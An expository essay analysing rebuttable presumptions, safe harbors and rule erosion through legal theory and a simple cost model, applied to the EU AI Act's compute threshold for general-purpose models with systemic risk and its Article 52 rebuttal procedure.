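# Rebuttable presumptions and safe harbors as hybrids of rules and standards

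## What rebuttable presumptions and safe harbors are

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model, one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. The provider may then try to convince the European Commission, the EU's executive body, that the model is an exception.

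A rebuttable presumption is a legal provision that draws a conclusion from an easily checked fact and keeps to it unless the affected party shows otherwise. A safe harbor is a set of conditions that protects whoever meets them from liability under a vaguer requirement. Both combine a bright line with case-by-case judgment. Negotiated exceptions may make that line less firm than a plain numerical limit, a possibility legislators faced long before there were compute thresholds measured in FLOP.

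The AI Act defines systemic risk as large-scale risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It uses training compute, the total number of operations that went into training a model, as a proxy for these capabilities, which are harder to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that compute is an imperfect proxy, but providers can estimate it without much trouble.

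### Rules and standards

*Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) gives a speed limit of 65 miles per hour as an example of a rule. A driver who goes faster has broken it, whatever the weather. "Drive reasonably" would be a standard, and a court would decide afterwards whether a driver had met it, given the rain, the traffic and the state of the tires. The court would penalize a driver doing 60 on ice and excuse one doing 70 on an empty road at noon. The speed limit leads to the wrong result in both cases, but every driver knows it in advance, and a police officer with a radar gun can apply it in seconds. The OECD's *Safe Harbours and Legal Presumptions in Competition Law* (2017) describes the same trade-off in business regulation, where bright lines are cheap to enforce but cover some conduct they shouldn't and miss some they should, while standards lead to fewer mistakes but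 cost more per case.

Legal scholars have never agreed on exactly where the boundary between rules and standards is. Clermont (2020), in *Rules, Standards, and Such*, quotes Louis Kaplow's economic definition, which depends only on whether lawmakers and courts give the law its content before or after people act. Clermont objects that this is always a matter of degree, since courts keep shaping rules as they apply them, and prefers to distinguish the two by form. On that view, a rule is a checklist of yes-or-no conditions, and a standard calls for measurement or weighing. The two definitions mostly coincide for present purposes, so here a rule is a command whose content is fixed in advance, and a standard is one whose content is worked out case by case.

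Much law is neither a pure rule nor a pure standard. Wilson (1995), in *Surveying the Forms of Doctrine on the Bright Line-Balancing Test Continuum*, complained that the debate had focused on the two pure types and neglected the hybrids between them, including exceptions and what Wilson called "escape hatches". Wilson also warned that the way courts apply a doctrinal form is at least as good a guide to its predictability as its wording. Two statutes with the same text can therefore differ greatly in how predictable they are.

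### The parts of a hybrid

Pierre Schlag, whom Clermont cites, divided every legal command into a trigger and a response. A rebuttable presumption also needs a way for someone to stop the response from following the trigger. An old example is the presumption that a properly mailed letter has arrived. The table shows how that presumption works under the North Dakota courts' *Rule 301. Presumptions in a Civil Case Generally*, beside the presumption in the AI Act. In the European Commission's published text of the Act, *Article 51* sets the threshold for the presumption and *Article 52* covers how to rebut it.

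| Part | The posted letter | The 10^25 line |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The sender duly posted the letter | Training used more than 10^25 FLOP |
| Default conclusion | The addressee received it | The model has high-impact capabilities, and so systemic risk |
| Who may contest | The party whom the presumption disadvantages | The model's provider |
| On what grounds | The letter never arrived | "Exceptionally", the model's specific characteristics mean that it presents no systemic risk |
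| How strong the evidence must be (the rebuttal standard) | Non-arrival is more probable than arrival | "Sufficiently substantiated arguments" that demonstrate the point |
| Who decides | The jury, or a judge sitting without one | The European Commission |
| What applies meanwhile | The presumption takes the place of evidence of arrival | The provider owes the duties for systemic-risk models |

A provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its objection. If they stopped, every provider would have a reason to object, if only for the delay. The objection must also rest on the model's "specific characteristics", which excludes a complaint that 10^25 is too low for models in general.

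Legislators choose the default conclusion for several reasons, and the presumption that a posted letter arrived illustrates two of them. Posted letters usually arrive, and the sender would struggle to prove arrival any other way. The OECD calls the second reason "proof proximity", meaning that the party with better access to the evidence should have to produce it. The same reasoning applies easily to AI regulation, because a developer knows far more about its own model than a regulator does.

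### Conclusive presumptions and the two burdens

In Justia's *2009 California Evidence Code* (2009), a presumption is an assumption that the law requires, while an inference is a deduction that someone may reasonably make from the facts. The code divides presumptions into rebuttable and conclusive ones.

No evidence can rebut a conclusive presumption. If the law conclusively presumed that posted letters arrive, proof that the mail van had burned would change nothing, and the law would in effect treat posting as delivery. The commentary to North Dakota's rule therefore classifies conclusive presumptions as substantive law rather than as presumptions. Under American antitrust law, price fixing between competitors is illegal whatever its effects. Some writers, the OECD notes, describe this as an irrebuttable presumption of harm, but it could equally be called a rule.

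A presumption can be formally rebuttable but nearly conclusive in practice. EU competition law presumes that certain agreements, such as those in which a manufacturer dictates its retailers' minimum prices, harm competition. The firms may argue that the restriction is necessary to create efficiencies, but according to the OECD, this is so hard to show that some commentators regard the presumption as an outright ban. EU law also presumes that a firm that exchanged information with its rivals and stayed in the market used what it learned. To rebut this presumption, the firm may have to prove that the exchange had no influence at all on its conduct.

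How hard a presumption is to rebut depends partly on whether it shifts the burden of production or the burden of persuasion. A party with the burden of production must offer some evidence on a point. A party with the burden of persuasion must convince the decision-maker, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The North Dakota commentary traces the choice between them to two American scholars of evidence, James Bradley Thayer and Edmund Morgan. Thayer held that a presumption shifts only the burden of production, so it bursts like a bubble once the opponent offers enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the other way. Morgan held that it also shifts the burden of persuasion.

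Suppose an insurer must prove that a customer received a notice, but can prove only that it posted one. If the customer offers no evidence in reply, the insurer wins the point under both Thayer's theory and Morgan's. The results differ if the customer testifies that no notice came and the jury finds the evidence evenly balanced. Under Thayer's theory, the testimony removes the presumption, so the insurer still has the burden of proof and loses. Under Morgan's theory, the customer has the burden of showing that the notice probably did not arrive, so the insurer wins.

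American jurisdictions differ on whether a presumption shifts the burden of persuasion. The federal rule, reproduced in Justia's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, follows Thayer and leaves the burden where it was. North Dakota chose Morgan's stronger version, on the ground that important social policies lie behind many presumptions. California has both kinds. Under the weaker kind, set out in Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 604*, the court must assume the presumed fact until contrary evidence appears and must then decide without regard to the presumption, although it may still treat the underlying fact, such as the posting of a letter, as ordinary evidence. The AI Act's wording is closer to Morgan's version, because the Commission must reject a provider's arguments if they fail to demonstrate the absence of systemic risk.

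### Safe harbors and sure shipwrecks

A safe harbor combines a bright-line rule with a vague standard. The rule protects anyone who meets it, and the standard governs everyone else. For example, a traffic code could require reasonable driving and add that anyone below 30 miles per hour counts as driving reasonably, so a driver at 28 would comply. Driving at 40 would not in itself break the law, but a court could ask whether it was reasonable.

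Morse (2025), in *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, defines a safe harbor as a provision that particular facts comply with the law, which leaves other facts unaddressed. The University of Texas School of Law's *Safe Harbors Aren’t Safe For All* (2025) gives Morse's example of E-Verify, the US government's online system for checking that a new employee may legally work. A successful check settles the matter. Without one, the employee may still prove the right to work another way, perhaps with a green card. Stumpff Morrison (2013), in *Case Law, Systematic Law, and a Very Modest Suggestion*, sees safe harbors as a kind of case law written in advance, in which the legislator keeps a vague standard as the default and settles the situations most likely to come up. Safe harbors are especially common in tax law, according to the tax scholar Emily Cauble, who groups them with presumptions as "rule-standard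 hybrids".

A safe harbor leaves open whether conduct outside it is legal, which can harm people who fall outside it. Morse argues that they may be treated as lawbreakers even though no law prohibits what they did, especially when intermediaries apply the safe harbor and would rather turn someone away than take a risk. The safe harbor can then become something like a rule.

Some safe harbors are only rebuttable presumptions of legality. The EU's "block exemptions", for example, shelter whole categories of business agreements from competition law if the firms' market shares stay below a ceiling and the agreement contains none of the listed serious restrictions. But the Commission can usually withdraw this protection from a particular agreement that threatens competition, according to the OECD.

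Under the AI Act, the Commission may place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the regulated class by an individual decision, called designation, if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act's presumption is therefore not a safe harbor for models below that threshold.

The reverse of a safe harbor is a line beyond which liability is certain, while the vague standard still governs everyone who has not crossed it. In the traffic code, driving above 100 miles per hour would always be unreasonable, and whether a lower speed was unreasonable would depend on the circumstances. Morse (2016), in *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks*, named this device a "sure shipwreck"; Stumpff Morrison calls it an "unsafe harbor". Beyond the line, it works like a conclusive presumption. According to *Convergence versus bunching* (2015), a blog post on Morse's article, the article's main claim is that safe harbors and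 sure shipwrecks give people different incentives.

### Four routes of erosion

Clermont lists resistance to erosion, the gradual loss of a rule's force, among the usual advantages of rules over standards. But a bright-line rule with a way out, such as a rebuttable presumption, can erode in at least four ways, and only some of them are visible in the text of statutes.

Erosion is most visible in case-level exceptions. A decision-maker exempts one party, then another that resembles it. A single exception isn't evidence of erosion, because any proxy misclassifies some parties and exceptions exist to correct those mistakes. Erosion starts when decision-makers use each exception to justify the next, which is how, as Clermont observes, rules turn into standards. Safe harbors can erode in the opposite way, when courts deny protection to conduct that meets their terms. American courts have presumed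 that exclusive-dealing contracts, which tie a dealer to one supplier, are lawful if they are short or easy to end. The OECD reports other rulings that condemned a dominant manufacturer's contracts even though its dealers could leave at will, because the courts also considered practical obstacles to leaving, such as high switching costs.

A weakening rebuttal standard is harder to see, because the trigger and the text stay the same while decision-makers come to accept less evidence in rebuttal. A court that drifted from Morgan's theory to Thayer's would weaken every presumption it handled in this way. A subtler weakening could occur under the AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models. The Commission says in its guidelines that it expects this level to change over time. As the frontier advances, it becomes easier to argue that a model of a given ability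 lacks high-impact capabilities. That is sensible if the danger lies in being at the frontier, but if it lies in what a model can do in absolute terms, the standard will have loosened without anyone deciding that it should.

The third route, avoiding the trigger, needs no decision-maker. A precisely defined threshold is easier to obey, but also easier to evade. A developer could stop training just short of 10^25 FLOP, or could get more capability out of each operation and so keep a more capable model under the threshold, whether or not evasion was the purpose. Since nobody has to apply for anything, avoidance leaves no record of decisions for researchers to count.

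Finally, regulators can change the threshold itself. Raising it releases a whole group at once, whereas an exception releases one party. Article 51 directs the Commission to amend the AI Act's thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, a measure that changes details of an EU law under a power granted by that law. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they get more capability from the same compute. There is reason to raise it if frontier models are trained with far more than 10^25 floating-point operations. An increase may reflect a change in the risk, or it may weaken the rule in response to lobbying, and it may be difficult for outsiders to tell which has happened.

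Resistance to erosion matters most if AI risk grows in small steps. Suppose each new model is only slightly more capable than the last. Its provider can truthfully say that it adds almost nothing to the risk already on the market, and a regulator who judges the case on its merits may well agree each time. After twenty such decisions the risk has grown considerably, but no single decision looks like the mistake. Philosophers call this problem the paradox of the heap, because no single grain turns scattered sand into a heap. A fixed line stops the provider's argument at a point chosen in advance, and a hybrid does the same but then lets each provider reopen it. If the risk instead comes in large, obvious jumps, case-by-case judgment has a fair chance of catching them, and a line that never yields may mostly add burdens.

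## What legal theory and economics predict

Legal theorists and economists have given reasons to expect that a rule that allows exceptions will last, but also that it will gradually weaken. Their arguments differ mostly over whether, after the first few exceptions, the burden of proof keeps further ones rare or each exception makes the next easier to win.

### Why a line with a way out might hold

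The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer analyzed a rule as a link between a "factual predicate", the fact that triggers the rule, and the rule's purpose. Gillette (1997), in *Rules and Reversibility*, borrows the term and stresses that the link is only probable. Lawmakers accept occasional bad results to avoid the greater burden of examining every case. In that sense every rule rests on a presumption, and rules differ in how hard they are to displace.

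Schauer thought a rule could yield in extreme cases and still work as a rule, as long as decision-makers didn't set it aside whenever it produced a slightly wrong result. The same applies to a compute threshold. If a regulator exempted every model that seemed harmless on balance, the threshold would do little more than determine which providers had to file paperwork. Most providers would treat the threshold as binding if the regulator exempted models only on strong and specific evidence.

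The burden of persuasion also changes who gains from delay. A regulator applying a vague standard has to build a case before it can act, so the firm benefits when the regulator is understaffed or timid. Under a presumption that the firm is covered, those same weaknesses favor regulation, because a firm that files nothing, or files something inconclusive, stays regulated.

In *Presumptions and Burdens of Proof as Tools for Legal Stability and Change*, Frankel describes a similar pull toward the status quo in American lawsuits between shareholders and company managers. The law presumes that the managers acted properly, so shareholders who prove nothing lose. Shareholders can't argue that a board made a bad decision until they have shown that it was poorly informed or that its members had a personal interest in the outcome. Only then does the burden pass to the managers and the court examine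 the deal itself. A regulator could protect a threshold in the same way, by refusing to weigh a model's overall safety until the provider had pointed to a specific feature that set the model apart.

Frankel concedes that the presumption in favor of managers may be inefficient, since managers know more about their own decisions than shareholders do. A presumption against AI developers puts the burden on the better-informed side. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating the most advanced AI systems, treats developers' superior knowledge as a reason to make them responsible for working out adequate safety practices, while regulators judge the result.

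The burden of proof also affects which evidence prevails. In *Harnessing Litigation by Contract Design*, Scott and Triantis (2005) study commercial contracts with vague terms, where each side in a dispute proposes the measure of performance that suits it. A party has an advantage when its opponent bears the burden of proof, and a larger one when the standard of proof is high. An AI provider seeking release will offer the tests on which its model looks least capable. If the provider has to convince the regulator, the regulator can reject those tests without producing better ones.

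The preceding analysis compares the hybrid with a plain rule that nobody bends, but such rules are uncommon. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, lists pressure for justice in individual cases among the basic limits on legal certainty. Korobkin imagines courts that occasionally excuse drivers who speed to avoid a collision or to get a sick friend to the hospital, although the speed limit has no such exception. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that rigid rules can lead officials to exercise discretion covertly, as when they find a result absurd and quietly stop enforcing the rule. A formal way to depart from the rule makes these decisions visible, so others can count them. Frankel calls presumptions "far more flexible and less brittle than rules" because courts can adjust the burdens while they learn whether the underlying rule is worth keeping.

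### Why it might wear away

Frankel also describes how part of an irrebuttable presumption became rebuttable. Managers must not commit their company to deals in which they have a personal stake. At one time, the only exception was for deals to which the shareholders gave informed consent, and shareholders could undo a deal if they hadn't consented. Over time, American courts began to approve such deals when they were fair to the company, even if some shareholders had not agreed, and courts and statutes allowed groups within the company to consent on the shareholders' behalf. The law had presumed that managers with a conflict of interest would put themselves first and that the resulting deal would not benefit the shareholders. The first presumption stayed irrebuttable, but managers could now rebut the second.

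A shareholder can refuse consent for any reason or none, but a court needs criteria. Frankel reports that these criteria multiplied and that their links to the original presumption weakened. In Frankel's judgment, the changing burdens of proof in takeover litigation had made the law "practically incoherent". So the duty to give reasons, which seems to guard against careless exceptions, also gave courts grounds for new ones. However, Frankel chose this field because its presumptions were so volatile, so it is probably closer to a worst case than a typical one.

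Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, explains how one decision can lead to another even where a principled distinction separates them. The distinction helps only if later voters, legislators and judges draw it. Volokh's main example is gun registration, which might lead to confiscation because confiscating guns is easier when the government knows whose homes to search. A first successful rebuttal similarly makes later ones easier. The first provider has to find out which tests to run and which arguments persuade the regulator, and the next provider can copy them.

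Other mechanisms in Volokh's account would affect the regulator and the public. People often infer from the existence of a legal decision that the reasons for it are sound, and then accept further proposals that rest on the same reasons. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, a blog version of part of the article, adds that this effect depends on the justification people perceive, which may be broader than the one the decision-maker had in mind. People also let small changes pass because each seems too minor to fight over. Where the law requires equal treatment, a court may hold that the state cannot grant something to one party and refuse it to another.

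The difficulty of applying an exception can undermine the law around it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* recalls that the US Supreme Court came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the justices thought the test for obscenity was so hard to administer. Abolishing the exception would have moved the law closer to a plain rule protecting speech. A regulator overwhelmed by rebuttals might likewise stop allowing them, or it might start approving them with less scrutiny.

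Repeated dealings add to the provider's advantage. *Rules versus Standards* points out that a firm that is large relative to its market may deliberately behave less well now to get softer regulation later, if it knows that the regulator will set the requirement by studying the firm's compliance costs. A developer with several models over a threshold can also choose the order in which to contest them, whereas the regulator has to take the cases as they come. The developer can begin with the most innocuous model and, if it succeeds, cite that result when it contests the second.

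Rebuttal evidence may become easier to manipulate over time. Scott and Triantis observe that a measure is harder to game when nobody knows in advance whether a court will use it. A teacher whose contract specifies a test, for example, is more likely to "teach to the test" than one who might be judged by any of several measures. By this reasoning, rebuttal evidence is at first harder to game than the compute threshold, which everybody knows. But once the regulator has accepted one provider's test results, other providers know which tests matter and can train their models to do well on them.

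Exceptions are also hard to take back. Gillette explains that people value what they already have more than what they might gain, so a group will usually spend more to keep a legal benefit than its rivals will spend to remove it. The group probably won the benefit by being better organized. Small refinements of a statute, such as an exemption for a single model, meet less resistance than repeal because no other organized group loses much by them.

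None of this makes erosion inevitable. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Volokh's article on slippery slope arguments, notes that one step can make another more likely without making it highly likely. Volokh accepts that slippery slopes are improbable where voters and legislators are fully rational and have unlimited time, and that some mechanisms make the second step less likely after the first. His cases are mostly hypotheticals based on real controversies, and they mainly involve legislatures and courts rather than agencies. The article is good evidence that erosion can happen, but it doesn't estimate how often it does.

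Precedent can even make the law firmer. Korobkin imagines a law that requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments. One court rules that an apartment without heat isn't habitable, and a second court relies on that ruling to treat every unheated apartment as uninhabitable, so the vague standard now contains a rule. Reasoned rebuttals could harden in the same way into a short list of known exemptions, depending largely on the kind of reason the regulator gives. If the regulator releases a model because it cannot write working computer code, later applicants can use that reason only if their models can't either. But if it releases a model because it is only slightly more capable than one already released, every later applicant can make the same argument by comparing its model with the one before it, which brings back the paradox of the heap.

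### Whether the line still coordinates expectations

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that some limits hold because they stand out. One of his examples was poison gas, which the main armies in Europe refrained from using against each other in the Second World War. Each side could recognize "no gas" as a limit, and expect the other to recognize it, without negotiating. A limit that allowed some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and in what circumstances.

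A serious objection to exits is that a developer may be willing to accept costly duties as long as its competitors do too, but may no longer be willing if a competitor can argue its way out, even if few have tried.

But some exceptions leave the line as conspicuous as before. Ambulances may exceed the speed limit without leading other drivers to conclude that the limit has gone. Korobkin's example is a law that gives custody of children to the mother after a divorce unless she is addicted to drugs, in which case the father gets it. The exception complicates the rule, but a lawyer can still predict the result. Wilson reports that Schauer saw an exception as the intersection of two rules, which in the ambulance's case are one for speed and one for emergencies. Coordination suffers when nobody can predict the exceptions. If judges often excused fast driving for reasons that varied from case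 to case, drivers would in effect face a standard.

Competitors also need to know why a developer's rebuttal of a presumption succeeded. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) compares fixed rules with safety cases, which are structured arguments by developers that their systems are safe enough. It lists lower transparency as a disadvantage of safety cases, because rules are typically public, clear-cut and fairly short, and so easier for third parties to scrutinize. A rebuttal resembles a small safety case. If the regulator keeps it confidential, competitors learn that it succeeded but not why, and they may assume that the grounds were weak.

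Volokh's discussion of constitutional rights suggests a way to make an exit less threatening. A firm limit further along can make people more willing to accept a small step now, because they worry less about where it will lead. A legislature could set a second, higher threshold beyond which the presumption becomes conclusive. Providers between the two thresholds could still argue their cases, and everyone would know the point beyond which they could not.

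### How people move toward and away from the line

The line affects what happens to people who cross it, and it also changes what they do beforehand. Morse argues that safe harbors, where conduct is certainly legal, and sure shipwrecks, where it is certainly illegal, change that behavior differently.

In Morse's example of a safe harbor, described by the University of Texas School of Law, a government promises not to question lobbyists who treat an official to a meal costing $10 or less. Lobbyists will then usually spend exactly $10, because the safe harbor draws spending toward its limit from both above and below. Someone who would have spent $15 spends less to avoid questions, and someone who would have spent $4 may as well spend more.

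A sure shipwreck affects behavior differently. Suppose that any meal over $10 were automatically improper, and that a standard of reasonableness governed cheaper ones. A lobbyist who would have spent $15 must now spend less, but a $9.90 meal could still be found unreasonable, so a cautious lobbyist may spend only $5. A bolder one will spend the full $10. How far people stay below the limit depends on how they expect officials to apply the standard.

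As a tax lawyer, Morse saw clients strain to fit inside safe harbors when the law didn't require it. This can make a safe harbor stricter in practice than on paper. In 2004 the Texas Education Agency told school districts that having no more than 8.5% of their students in special education would not raise an audit flag. Over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%. The agency withdrew the policy in 2017, after a federal reprimand. Without a comparison group, these figures can't show how much of the fall the policy caused, but the share ended up very close to the safe harbor's limit.

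People who adjust to a safe harbor may also put the burden on whoever is least able to resist. In the 1990s the US Department of Education said it would treat a college's sports program as nondiscriminatory if the proportions of male and female athletes were close to those in the student body. Some colleges complied by shrinking men's teams. They tended to choose wrestling and gymnastics, which had fewer powerful supporters, and Morse says no college cut its football team.

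These cases suggest that when the law lets people justify crossing a line, the line may still hold for reasons that have little to do with the burden of proof, because cautious people never try to cross it. They also show that such a line can do harm when people keep to it too closely. Legislators don't always draw these lines. Davies (2026), in *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors*, notes that the US Congress almost never labels a provision a "safe harbor", and describes judges and officials discovering and developing safe harbors in its statutes. The judges and officials who apply a line can therefore often change it.

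A provider approaching a rebuttable presumption has to weigh what it would lose by staying below the trigger against the expense and likely result of a rebuttal. The easier it is to rebut the presumption, the less reason the provider has to stay below the trigger. Tightening the rebuttal standard may therefore lead to fewer exceptions and more models just below the threshold. That is a good result if a smaller training run produces a safer model, but a bad one if the provider gets the same capabilities from less compute.

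### When the exit is worth its mistakes

An exit from a rule corrects some mistakes and creates others. A small calculation shows when it is worth having. Suppose 100 AI models are above a threshold, *r* of them risky and *h* harmless. A plain rule regulates all of them. If regulating a harmless model costs one unit, the rule costs *h* units.

Now let the providers rebut. Rebuttal releases a share *a* of the harmless models, which saves *h* × *a* units. It also releases a share *b* of the risky ones, and each of these costs *k* units, where *k* is how many times worse it is to miss a risky model than to regulate a harmless one. The presumption costs less than the plain rule when

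*h* × *a* > *r* × *b* × *k*

or, rearranged, when

*k* < (*h* / *r*) × (*a* / *b*)

The first fraction depends on how well the threshold picks out risky models, and the second on how well the rebuttal test distinguishes risky models from harmless ones. The table compares a lenient test, which releases 80% of harmless models and 5% of risky ones, with a strict test, which releases 40% and 0.5%.

| Models over the threshold | Rebuttal test | Harmless models released | Risky models released | Presumption costs less than a plain rule if *k* is below |
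|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 risky, 10 harmless | Lenient | 8 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 90 risky, 10 harmless | Strict | 4 | 0.45 | 8.9 |
| 50 risky, 50 harmless | Lenient | 40 | 2.5 | 16 |
| 50 risky, 50 harmless | Strict | 20 | 0.25 | 80 |

When 90 of the 100 models are risky, the lenient test is better than the plain rule only if *k*, the ratio of the harm from missing a risky model to the harm from regulating a harmless one, is below about 2. Few people who worry about large-scale harm would accept a ratio that low. The strict test helps only half as many harmless models, but it is better than the lenient test once *k* exceeds about 1, and better than the plain rule until *k* reaches 8.9. When 50 of the 100 are risky, the lenient test is best for *k* below about 9, the strict test from there up to 80, and the plain rule above 80.

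So the standard for rebuttal can matter as much as whether an exit exists, which is a reason to read the AI Act's wording closely. None of these exits is good enough for someone who thinks missing a risky model is a thousand times worse than a needless classification.

#### The age of the threshold

The mix of risky and harmless models changes as a threshold ages. Gillette imagines a speed limit of 60 miles per hour that suits today's cars and roads, while engineers work on improvements that will make 80 safe. Legislators could in theory raise the limit then, but whoever benefits from the old limit will defend it, and judges who apply a precise number have little reason to ask whether it still makes sense. Korobkin likewise finds standards more attractive where the right answer changes quickly.

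If risk depends on being near the frontier, a fixed compute threshold will catch more and more harmless models as the frontier advances. In the table, going from 10 harmless models to 50 under the strict test raises the limit on *k* from 8.9 to 80. An exit therefore becomes more valuable as the threshold catches more harmless models. The regulator can also learn from rebuttals that the threshold needs changing. Under a plain rule, Gillette warns, officials who never look for exceptions are less likely to notice that conditions have changed.

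Better algorithms have the opposite effect. If developers can get dangerous capabilities from less compute, a larger share of the models above the threshold will be risky, and some risky models will fall below it. An exit can only release models that are above the threshold, so it does nothing about the risky ones below.

This makes a count of successful rebuttals hard to interpret. The lenient test with a well-aimed threshold releases an average of 12.5 models in 100, while the strict test with an outdated threshold releases about 20. The regulator with the strict test looks more permissive, but it releases only one-eighteenth as many risky models. A rising number of exceptions may be a sign of erosion, or it may mean that rebuttals are making up for an outdated threshold.

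#### If only confident providers apply

The shares *a* and *b* refer to all models over the threshold, including those whose providers never ask for release. Muchmore cites George Priest and Benjamin Klein's argument that the disputes that reach a court may be highly unrepresentative of legal disputes in general. Similarly, the models whose providers try to rebut the presumption are probably unrepresentative of all models over the threshold.

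In the earlier example of the lenient test with 90 risky models, suppose every provider of a harmless model applies, but only one in five providers of risky models does, because the rest expect to lose. Then *b* falls from 5% to 1%, and the limit on *k* rises from 1.8 to 8.9, just as it did under the strict test, so self-selection has the same effect on the limit as a higher rebuttal standard. The success rate among applicants also rises, from 12.5% to about 32%, although the regulator now releases fewer risky models.

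A provider may instead be confident because it has money and lawyers. Suppose every provider of a risky model applies, but half the providers of harmless models don't because they are too small. Then *a* falls to 40%, *b* stays at 5%, and the exit is worth having only if *k* is below 0.9. An expensive rebuttal procedure can therefore help or hurt, depending on which providers it deters.

#### What the calculation leaves out

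The calculation ignores the cost of hearing rebuttals, and it treats the 100 models as fixed, although a threshold changes what developers build. It divides models into risky and harmless, when risk comes in degrees, and it uses one average *k* for all the risky ones, though a few might be far more dangerous than the rest. It also treats a release as final, but *k* would be lower if the regulator could withdraw a release quickly.

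More important for the question of erosion, it holds *a* and *b* fixed. Suppose that *k* is 5 and that the strict test applies to 90 risky models and 10 harmless ones. The presumption is better than the plain rule when *b* is 0.5%, but if *b* rises to 0.9% and *a* stays the same, the plain rule is better. The regulator would then be releasing one risky model for every 125 or so over the threshold instead of one for every 220, a change nobody could detect in a few dozen decisions.

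If Volokh is right about how decisions spread, one mistake can lead to others. When later applicants can copy a mistaken release, the harm from that release includes any harm from the risky models released as a result.

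## The EU AI Act's presumption, step by step

The AI Act links training compute to systemic risk in two steps. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and it treats any model with those capabilities as presenting systemic risk. Article 52 lets the provider contest the result. Guidelines from July 2025 explain how the European Commission would handle such a challenge, and some of the details that make the presumption hard to rebut appear only in those guidelines.

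Aldermoor, an invented company, plans a text and speech model for Europe's smaller languages. It expects training to take 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure the European Commission uses to illustrate how providers should report compute. That is more than twice the threshold, but Aldermoor doesn't expect its model to come close to the best on the market.

### Two ways into the regulated class

Under Article 51, a model falls in the regulated class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. Read literally, the article also covers a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, if it matches the leading models, even without a Commission decision. But the Commission recognizes only compute-based triggers for the duty to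 notify until it adopts further tests, so the provider of such a model could wait to notify the Commission until somebody noticed the model.

Lawmakers meant the 10^25 threshold to change over time. *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, calls it an "initial threshold" that should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve and eventually used alongside benchmarks. It also calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability.

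Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, contrasts this "peremptory" number with the definition of high-impact capabilities, which Carey calls "recursive" because it refers to what the most advanced models can already do. Carey also writes that models over the threshold count as systemic-risk models regardless of their capabilities. This holds when a model first crosses the threshold, but if the provider then files a rebuttal, the outcome depends on the recursive definition.

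### Estimating compute before training

The trigger is the most rule-like part of the scheme. Aldermoor has to estimate its compute before the large pre-training run, in which the model learns its general abilities from bulk data. One method the Commission accepts is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. With 200 billion parameters and 19 trillion tokens, Aldermoor gets

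6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.9 × 10^13) ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. At a peak of 989 trillion operations a second per chip and 40% utilization, 10,000 chips would need about 67 days to reach the same total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, checked the simple formula on the large language model Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation.

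Even this number is inexact, because the European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 may really be at 1.04 × 10^25, so providers below the threshold have to keep monitoring their compute. They should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If Aldermoor generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100.

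One of the more generous exclusions covers distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing "parent" model. The developer need not count the compute used to train the parent. A company could therefore use a lot of compute to train a parent and sell a capable imitation that stays below the threshold, although the threshold would apply to the parent if the company put it on the EU market. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of compute gives developers a reason to choose designs that technically comply but defeat the definition's purpose.

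### Notice, with the arguments attached

Aldermoor has two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when it knows that the model will cross the threshold. According to recital 112, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure*, developers allocate compute in advance and so can know before training ends whether a model will cross it. Lawmakers consider early notice especially important for open-source models, because compliance measures may be harder to apply after release. The two-week limit is a plain rule, but the date on which a company "knows" is open to argument. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins.

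Article 52 provides for arguments against classification only "with its notification". Aldermoor must therefore explain, before its model exists, what the model will be unable to do. The Commission accepts forecast benchmark results, such as extrapolations from how performance grows with scale. It also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, training data, expected use of tools and anything else that bears on its capabilities.

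According to Erben and colleagues, compute helps to predict a model's average performance across many tasks but is unreliable for predicting its performance on any single task. This weakens such forecasts, because a regulator may worry more about one dangerous skill than about the average. Recital 111 states that a model's full range of capabilities may be better understood once it is on the market. The provider therefore has to make its case when it and the Commission know least about the model.

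Erben and colleagues suggested notifying in stages, with a short filing before training, a fuller one afterwards and another when the model is final. The Commission requires only one filing and reopens decisions if something unexpected emerges later.

### What the provider has to show

Under Article 52, a model above the threshold may "exceptionally" present no systemic risk. The word implies that the Commission should expect few such cases, but it doesn't cap their number. The tests for deciding them are in the rest of the article and in the guidelines.

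Article 52 puts the burden of persuasion on the provider, here Aldermoor, so a company whose evidence is relevant but inconclusive still loses. The guidelines call this a "burden of adducing evidence", which by itself could mean only a burden of production.

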